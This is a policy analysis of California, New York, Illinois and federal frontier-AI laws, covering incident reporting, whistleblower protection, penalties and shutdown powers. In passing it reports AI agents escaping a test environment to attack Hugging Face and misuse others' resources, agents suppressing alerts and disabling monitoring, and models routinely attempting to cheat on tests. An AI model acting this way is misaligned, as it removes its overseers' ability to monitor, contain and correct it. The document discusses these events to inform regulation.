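The request reversed OpenAI's position from 2025, when it lobbied against SB 53 and wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that OpenAI now wanted to use those costs against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, said the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller companies would have to pay for more staff and monitoring technology, but added that the rules might be needed anyway.

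Any such advantage would be limited if the duties applied only to companies that can already afford to train frontier models. OpenAI has a more direct commercial reason to want the rule. It says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal duty would impose similar delays on its rivals. That serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also how safety rules stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. California should judge the proposal on whether monitoring would catch dangerous behavior, and the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that it would.

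OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models in this way without a law. The legislature was in the last days of its session and didn't change SB 53.

Legislators returned to the subject in December with Bauer-Kahan's AB 1. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, says the bill would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The reporting requirement matters more for such cases, because the attack injured nobody and so would not have met even the lower threshold. Wiener, who told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong, now supports amending it.

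### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The argument for reporting them is that disasters are too rare and too harmful to be the main source of lessons. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976 for this reason. A reporting law also adds little when an AI system has killed 50 people, because officials would hear about it anyway.

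Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They argue that because the current reports require so little, states can ask for more of them and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

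The main drawback of a reporting duty is the number of reports it could produce. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so requiring companies to report every attempt to break a rule could make the serious cases hard to find. Yet companies disclosed only dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the months before AB 1, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Even if the true number were several times higher, a small team of officials could read the reports.

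A sensible rule would require developers to report promptly when someone steals a frontier model's weights or a model gains unauthorized access to systems outside its test environment, even if no one is harmed. A developer can usually tell whether either has happened without deciding what the model intended or how much the incident increased catastrophic risk. Attempts that the developer's controls stopped could go into the quarterly summaries on internal use. California and Illinois would then need to let officials share those summaries.

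Reporting also takes engineers' time, which is scarce during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, with a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident. They also worry that companies will avoid looking for problems if they are punished for finding them, and suggest letting developers combine and anonymize some reports. That would work for minor failures, but after an attack on another company, officials need to know which developer was responsible.

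Wider definitions will achieve little if officials can't deal with the reports they receive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues count sorting incident reports by urgency among the choices California still has to make. The state also needs to be able to ask follow-up questions, because a short statement about the Hugging Face attack would not have explained how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, or how quickly OpenAI noticed.

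OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into those matters. METR and Redwood could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. A state that widened its definition of an incident without giving officials the power to investigate would still depend on the developer for information.

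## Protection for employees who report dangers

If a developer hides a safety problem, officials may learn of it only from someone who works there. That person risks being fired, because most American employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for making certain kinds of reports to certain people.

SB 315 and California's SB 53 both protect frontier developers' employees who report dangers. New York's legislators removed these protections from the RAISE Act. Bills in Michigan and Congress would protect more people than SB 53 does.

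### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that the law protects only reports of suspected legal violations. It therefore protects an employee who reports fraud, but it may not protect one who reports that the company plans to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, because no state law forbids the release.

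SB 53 narrows this gap indirectly. It prohibits large frontier developers from breaking promises in their safety frameworks, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or leaving critical safety incidents unreported. Any employee can report these violations under the general law. The general law still doesn't cover dangers that a developer's framework doesn't address, and a vague framework leaves more dangers uncovered.

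In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that existing law was enough. They cited a state rule on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The state rule fits poorly because a model that could help a terrorist endangers the public more than the developer's employees. Sarbanes-Oxley also fits poorly because it mainly protects reports of fraud at publicly traded companies.

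The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads, as well as California's health care law, had for years protected reports about practices that may be legal, although Senator Wiener called such protection "a very bold new step." Legislators in other states can therefore borrow from laws that courts are already familiar with.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. It protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

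- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53.

The employee doesn't have to be right, but the belief must be reasonable given what he or she knows.

The section protects only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees may use the attorney general's existing hotline. The section doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, private safety groups or the public. It also doesn't cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although employees can report legal violations there under the general law. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no legal violation, so a protected report might not lead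 to any action.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example through workplace notices or a yearly written notice.

An employee who sues must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not be the main one. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing this burden on the developer matters because it holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher a week after she contacts the attorney general, and claims the reason was that she had been missing deadlines. The timing would help her with the first step. The developer would then need strong evidence,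 such as written warnings from before her report.

While the case continues, a judge can order the company to stop or undo the retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from coming forward. A successful employee can also recover attorney's fees. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, but LawAI doubts that this would deter a large frontier developer. A lawsuit for damages is probably the stronger deterrent.

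#### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that a danger or violation exists. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response.

The company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. The board can therefore learn of a danger even if a manager would rather keep it quiet.

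LawAI expects that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An honest suspicion is enough to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee who is identified may not be protected.

### Who counts as a covered employee

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or narrowly to include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide. Until then, employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law cannot be sure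 they are covered, and could lose their jobs if they are not.

The Labor Code uses wider definitions than the rest of SB 53. Its list of critical safety incidents includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, which makes the broad reading more plausible. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, so a covered employee could report a danger from a model too small to count as a frontier model. These differences are probably leftovers from an earlier draft, since legislators narrowed both definitions elsewhere in September 2025, but they are part of the law.

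Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators replaced this language between September 2 and September 5, 2025. The Assembly committee's analysis noted that the change removed protection for outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a serious omission because frontier developers often use contractors for safety testing. Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

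Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

A covered employee's report qualifies if they have reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, even if nothing has happened yet. The newspaper's summary makes the law sound even narrower than it is, because it says a report qualifies only after someone has been hurt or if the employee accurately predicts a catastrophe. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, helps define who is covered but doesn't limit what they may report.

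That standard is still hard to apply to new technology, because an employee would have to judge whether a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep employees silent. It also notes that a model expected to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify.

### Illinois, New York and Michigan

Illinois's SB 315 copies California's definition of a covered employee, its notices and its anonymous reporting channel. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. But it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and attorney's fees. The act forbids retaliation but provides no remedy of its own, because it creates no private right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation.

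Employees' remedy is to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. The relevant section, *740 ILCS 174/15*, protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. SB 315 amended this section to also cover reports of violations of the frontier law.

Courts haven't yet defined "good faith belief", but an article in the National Law Review suggests that an honest belief may be enough, which would be easier to show than a reasonable one. An Illinois employee would usually be better protected under the general act than under SB 315's own section.

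SB 315 also has a drafting error in its public-records exemption for covered employees' reports. The exemption cites Section 30 of the act, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20, which covers their reports. Read literally, it does not apply to those reports, so a state that borrows the text should correct the section number.

*New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, a May 2025 article by Whistleblower Network News, described the protections that New York's RAISE Act bill itself contained at the time. The California committee's analysis, written that September, still listed protections for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation, but it linked to an earlier print of the bill than the one both houses had passed in June. The current RAISE Act leaves the matter to New York's general whistleblower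 law.

New York's general whistleblower law still protects workers who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law also covers independent contractors, as the Central New York Business Journal reported, and according to LawAI, a significant danger to a single person can be enough. New York thus protects more people than California, against a wider range of dangers, even though it has no whistleblower rules specific to AI. However, it doesn't require frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

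Michigan's HB 4668, the *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), would cover corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks. It would protect them from retaliation for reporting to state or federal authorities, unless they knew the reports were false. The bill would also require an anonymous internal channel, but its ban on retaliation mentions only reports to the authorities. A company could therefore punish someone for using the channel without breaking that ban.

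The bill would make it hard for employees to win in court. They would have only 90 days to sue and would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that they were "about to make a report". That requirement makes sense for someone the company dismissed before they could report, but the bill applies it to everyone who sues. The company would face a fine of at most $500, although a court could also award damages, back wages and reinstatement.

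### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would apply to a hospital using AI as well as to a frontier developer. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people at their company with the power to act.

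The bill would protect employees who report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. For example, an employee would be protected for warning that a foreign government could copy a model's weights, even if nobody had yet done so. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

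A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill takes its procedure from a federal aviation law, which sets a 90-day deadline for complaints and uses much the same two-step burden of proof as SB 53. If the department hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's longer time limits, of up to six years in most cases, apply to this lawsuit, so a worker who relied on them and skipped the complaint could lose the right to sue.

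A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. A researcher earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would lose $450,000 in pay, so the company would owe $900,000 before interest and other compensation.

The bill would also prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights or force workers into private arbitration. Confidential arbitration can keep both the retaliation and the danger out of public view. States can't easily copy the arbitration provision, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides many state limits on arbitration agreements.

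Contracts have been a particular problem in the AI industry. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't mention former employees or threats to take back equity.

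Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). His office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had endorsed it. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no activity there as of July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

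### One contractor's report under each law

Suppose a frontier developer hires a biologist as an independent contractor to test an unreleased model. She finds that it can guide a novice through growing a virus that could kill thousands of people. Her manager ignores the result. The developer made no promise about this kind of test in its safety framework, so releasing the model breaks no law. She tells the state attorney general, and the developer ends her contract.

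| Law or bill | Would it protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | It covers only employees who report legal violations |
| SB 53 | Probably not | The danger qualifies, but she isn't an employee |
| SB 315 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Only if a court treated her as an employee | The danger qualifies under both |
| New York's general law | Probably | It covers contractors and serious lawful dangers |
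| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | Yes | It covers contractors who assess critical risks |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Probably | It covers contractors and failures to respond to serious dangers |

LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full time for the developer on a long contract could argue in California that she was really an employee, but she would risk her income by relying on that argument.

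Her manager's response matters under the federal bill because, if she had gone to the authorities before the company had a chance to act on her result, the company might not yet have failed to respond appropriately. Similarly, under New York's law, workers are generally expected to try to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent danger.

A worker's location matters even more. California's Labor Code protects people who work under California employment law, and New York's wider protection wouldn't help a contractor in San Francisco. One state's strict publication rules can benefit readers everywhere, but its whistleblower protection doesn't reach workers in other states. A state where developers employ few people can do little to protect the workers most likely to see a dangerous result.

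### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that they might have shared material with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe what they had done.

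The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

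Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements, because it depends on what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's policies allowed, and whether the company had tolerated similar sharing before. OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

### Trade secrets and false reports

Companies have secrets worth protecting. A report about a dangerous model could include details of its training or a method for getting around its safeguards. Gandhi, who supported the narrower definition in SB 53, argued that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might misuse the law against companies.

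This concern is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. The contractor who tested the model already knows the secret. SB 53 would let an employee with the same knowledge report it to the attorney general, under the same confidentiality rules as incident reports. A wider definition of who may report would still increase the number of sensitive documents the state holds, so the state would need to store them securely.

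The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal trade secrets to officials in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of serious public dangers.

The trade groups also objected that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective, particularly in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. They preferred to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because that gives companies and employees a clearer standard. But a test based on illegality excludes the cases legislators wrote the new protection to cover. Disagreement among experts is also a reason to let officials hear the warning, since a report alone doesn't impose a penalty or stop a release.

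None of these laws would protect someone who knowingly lies. California, New York and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, which also excludes honest reports that have no reasonable basis. Michigan's bill would protect such reports as long as the employee didn't know they were false. The reasonable-belief test suits reports to the government, while good faith is enough for an internal channel, where the company can easily check a weak claim.

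A harder case is an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work and files a plausible report to make that more difficult. SB 53 lets a company discipline people for unrelated conduct, but if the employee shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must meet the clear and convincing standard. Some employers will keep a poor worker rather than risk a lawsuit. Careful performance records would reduce this problem, which is small compared with the harm that an unreported catastrophic danger could do.

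## Penalties, corrective orders and shutdown powers

A whistleblower or an auditor can reveal a violation, but only the state attorney general can seek penalties under California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier AI law. None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to fix a model or shut it down. California's governor and several of its legislators now want the state to have both powers.

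### Who can sue, and for how much

SB 53 penalizes large frontier developers for failing to publish a required document or send it to the state, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking their own safety frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

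Releasing a dangerous model is not on the list, so a developer whose framework promised little could do it without owing a penalty.

The maximum sums in the table come from KPMG's comparison of the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
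| Later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each | Up to $3 million each |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Only by covered employees, over retaliation | None | None |

A company that broke three promises would risk $3 million in penalties in California, and $7 million in New York or Illinois if the court treated the second and third as repeat violations. New York's original act set maximums ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation.

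Illinois also imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. That comes to $365,000 a year, a negligible amount for a company of this size.

Someone harmed by a model can't sue under any of these laws, but could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In that case, a broken promise in a published framework would be useful evidence that the developer had been careless.

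### New York's oversight office

In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, is responsible for implementing the RAISE Act, including receiving incident reports and making rules. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to agencies that mainly respond to disasters such as fires and floods.

The department is a sensible choice. Its staff are used to reading confidential files from powerful companies, and since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. But few of its staff will have worked on frontier models, so the office will need to hire people who have.

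The office has much less power over an AI developer than the department has over an insurer, whose license it can revoke. If the office finds a violation, it has to rely on the attorney general to sue.

### Does a $1 million penalty deter?

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For a company with $100 billion, it is 0.001%, or about five minutes.

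A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if it exceeds what the company gains from the violation, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. The violation pays if

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability that the state detects and proves the violation, and F is the penalty. If p is 20% and F is $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in about $274 million a day. Skipping a promised safety test would bring in more than the expected penalty if it raised a single day's revenue by 0.1%.

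SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company with $100 billion in revenue ignored a promise for 100 days and a court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $3 billion for the same company. Another state should copy the European approach, because a fixed maximum deters companies less as they grow.

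A lawsuit can hurt even a company that could easily pay the fine, because it can force the company to hand over internal documents and make its executives testify. A finding that the company lied about safety could also drive customers away. But damage to its reputation depends on the public learning what happened, and California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. A company that values its reputation might therefore worry more about an audit summary or a whistleblower than about the penalty.

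### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major case over a frontier developer's safety practices relies mainly on older laws. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

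The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. It also cites public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community, such as running a factory that pollutes a river. It doesn't cite SB 53. No case seeking penalties under SB 53 had become public by early December, although White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta's office is still monitoring whether developers comply. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't yet in force.

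The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after deliberately removing safeguards that its public models have. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

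Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

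The older laws have advantages for the state. Bonta doesn't have to prove that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and he can ask for a court order as well as penalties. The penalties could also be larger, because the unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation and California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a false statement reached. On that count, if a court found that a false safety claim had misled 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $250 million.

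The deception claim looks safer than the nuisance claim, because courts often compare a company's public statements with what it did. California courts have also accepted nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers, but applying nuisance law to a laboratory's research methods is newer. Even if Bonta wins, a judge without technical staff will have to supervise the changes, and the order will bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which gives some force to OpenAI's complaint about being singled out and is also a good argument for a rule that covers every developer.

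#### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

Bonta also has authority over OpenAI because a nonprofit founded the company and state attorneys general oversee charities' assets. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments.

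The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation would have the power to halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance and to stay in California.

These commitments go further than SB 53, which doesn't require companies to have a body that can stop a release. But OpenAI's own committee holds that power, and the state would have to show that the committee or the directors had failed to do what OpenAI promised. The commitments also can't serve as a model for regulating the whole industry, since most of OpenAI's competitors never had to ask an attorney general to approve their structure.

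### The report of November 18, 2026

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom's administration recommended that the state itself decide how safe frontier models must be. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California, it proposes that:

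- the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

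The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued for the first of these a year earlier, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It said a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, drawn partly from the industry's own commitments, and hold companies to them. It contrasted SB 53 with New York's original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safeguards and forbidden releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York dropped that ban before the law took effect.

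California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn off their models. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the enacted law doesn't list that disclosure among the topics a framework must cover. The new report proposes restoring SB 1047's requirement and adding a power to order shutdowns directly, which SB 1047 didn't give to any agency.

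Newsom still calls his veto of SB 1047 "the right decision at the time", Lost Coast Outpost reports. He planned an executive order in December to start the administrative work before any of the new bills pass. His term ends in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Becerra has expressed support for new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

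### AB 1: rewriting SB 53

Legislators introduced 21 AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, and committees can start work on them in January. AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, is the closest to the existing law. Bonta is a sponsor, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author.

The table combines the summary by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, with details from Lost Coast Outpost, Mowshowitz and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

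| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that makes a model a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not listed | A catastrophic risk |
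| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Risk assessment before internal use or release | As the developer's framework provides | Required |
| Outside checks | Optional | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |
| State orders | None | Emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

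The Office of Emergency Services would issue the emergency orders, either to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. Disclosure orders would let the office follow up on a developer's short initial report.

The one-casualty threshold is a weaker idea because it would make developers look for every way a model could seriously injure one person, which could take attention away from pandemics and large cyberattacks. Legislators could keep the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 casualties and still require reports of incidents that injure one person or nobody.

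### SB 27 and SB 11: slowing AI-run research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses the speed of AI development. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, fears that if models build better models, AI could become more capable faster than people can learn to control it. The bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

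The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing that developers use for frontier research, require them to devote a minimum share of computing to risk mitigation, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

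How much SB 27 slowed research would depend on how the state wrote the limits. Suppose it capped research at 50% of a developer's computing. A company with 100 units of computing could use 50 for research. If it bought another 100 units to serve customers, its research limit would rise to 100. A laboratory with 100 units and no customers would have to leave 50 idle or rent them out. A percentage cap would therefore favor companies with many customers and might not slow them much. An absolute cap would avoid both problems, but officials would have to choose the number.

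Companies would also dispute what counts as research. Customers' conversations with a model can become training data for the next one. Making a model more reliable at following instructions reduces risk and also improves the product, so a company could count much of its ordinary development as risk mitigation.

SB 11 would go further. Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a proposal for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is probably SB 11. The bill's effect would depend on whether legislators could define self-improvement without banning ordinary programming or leaving an easy loophole.

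### Would these powers work?

The best argument for emergency orders is that they work faster than lawsuits. Bonta sued in November, four months after the July attack on Hugging Face. If models had still been attacking other companies in that time, the state would have needed to stop them within hours, and a later fine would not have undone the damage.

Competition is the main argument for limits on research. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies were largely failing to adopt basic safety practices because none was willing to fall behind. A rule that binds every company removes much of that pressure. This may be why some support comes from within the industry. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and Microsoft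 has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI abilities.

#### Turning a model off

A developer can usually stop a model that runs on its own computers by ending the programs and cutting off access, but it can't recall a model whose weights have been published or stolen. Agents may also have started programs on other companies' machines. A useful shutdown plan would therefore list every place the model runs and every password it holds.

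The model must also be unable to interfere with a shutdown. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A shutdown that relied on the same monitoring software could fail when the state needed it. Developers should have to test their shutdown plans regularly, including with the monitoring disabled.

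An order also requires someone to notice the danger. OpenAI connected the July attack to its own models only after it was over, so an order at that point would have kept the models offline but not prevented the break-in. If the complaint is right about the warning signs in the weeks before, an evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen them in time. For this kind of attack, AB 1's evaluators and reporting deadlines may matter more than the shutdown power.

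#### Whether the state can judge

The Office of Emergency Services knows how to coordinate a response to an earthquake, but deciding whether a partly trained model is too dangerous to keep running takes different skills. An unnecessary shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on a model, in California and elsewhere. Officials who feared that disruption might wait too long to shut down a dangerous model.

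This is a strong objection to giving the office the power without the staff. The evaluators would help, and AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ specialists. Legislators could limit the harm from mistakes by making emergency orders expire after a few days unless a judge extends them, and by telling officials to use the narrowest order that works, such as one to disconnect a model from the internet.

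Officials would have to make harder judgments under SB 27. In an emergency, they would need to decide whether a particular model is causing or about to cause harm. To limit research computing, they would have to predict how a change in computing will affect the abilities of models that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, says that a year ago he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks self-improvement may be too close for California to wait.

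#### Relocation and competition

A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still be subject to SB 53 unless it also gave up its California customers. Limits on internal research are easier to escape, because a laboratory can move its researchers and much of its computing is already in other states. California could try to make compliance with those limits a condition of selling in the state, but that would invite a legal challenge.

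Developers beyond the state's reach, in China for example, could also use a slowdown to catch up. This objection is weak against an emergency order for one malfunctioning model, but serious against a long moratorium. A limit that California could lift as competitors got closer would do less harm than a fixed ban, though it would give every developer a reason to exaggerate how close those competitors were.

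The opposite complaint, that such rules protect the largest companies from smaller rivals, doesn't apply well to AB 1, because its spending test would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties. It applies better to a percentage cap under SB 27, which would burden a well-funded laboratory with few customers more than it would burden Google.

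## Regulatory sandboxes in the states and in Congress

A regulatory sandbox suspends or loosens named rules for one company while it tests a product, for a limited time and under supervision. AI sandboxes are usually for companies that sell products built on AI, whereas California's new bills would add duties for companies that train frontier models. Utah has had an AI sandbox since 2024 and Texas since January 2026, and Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal one.

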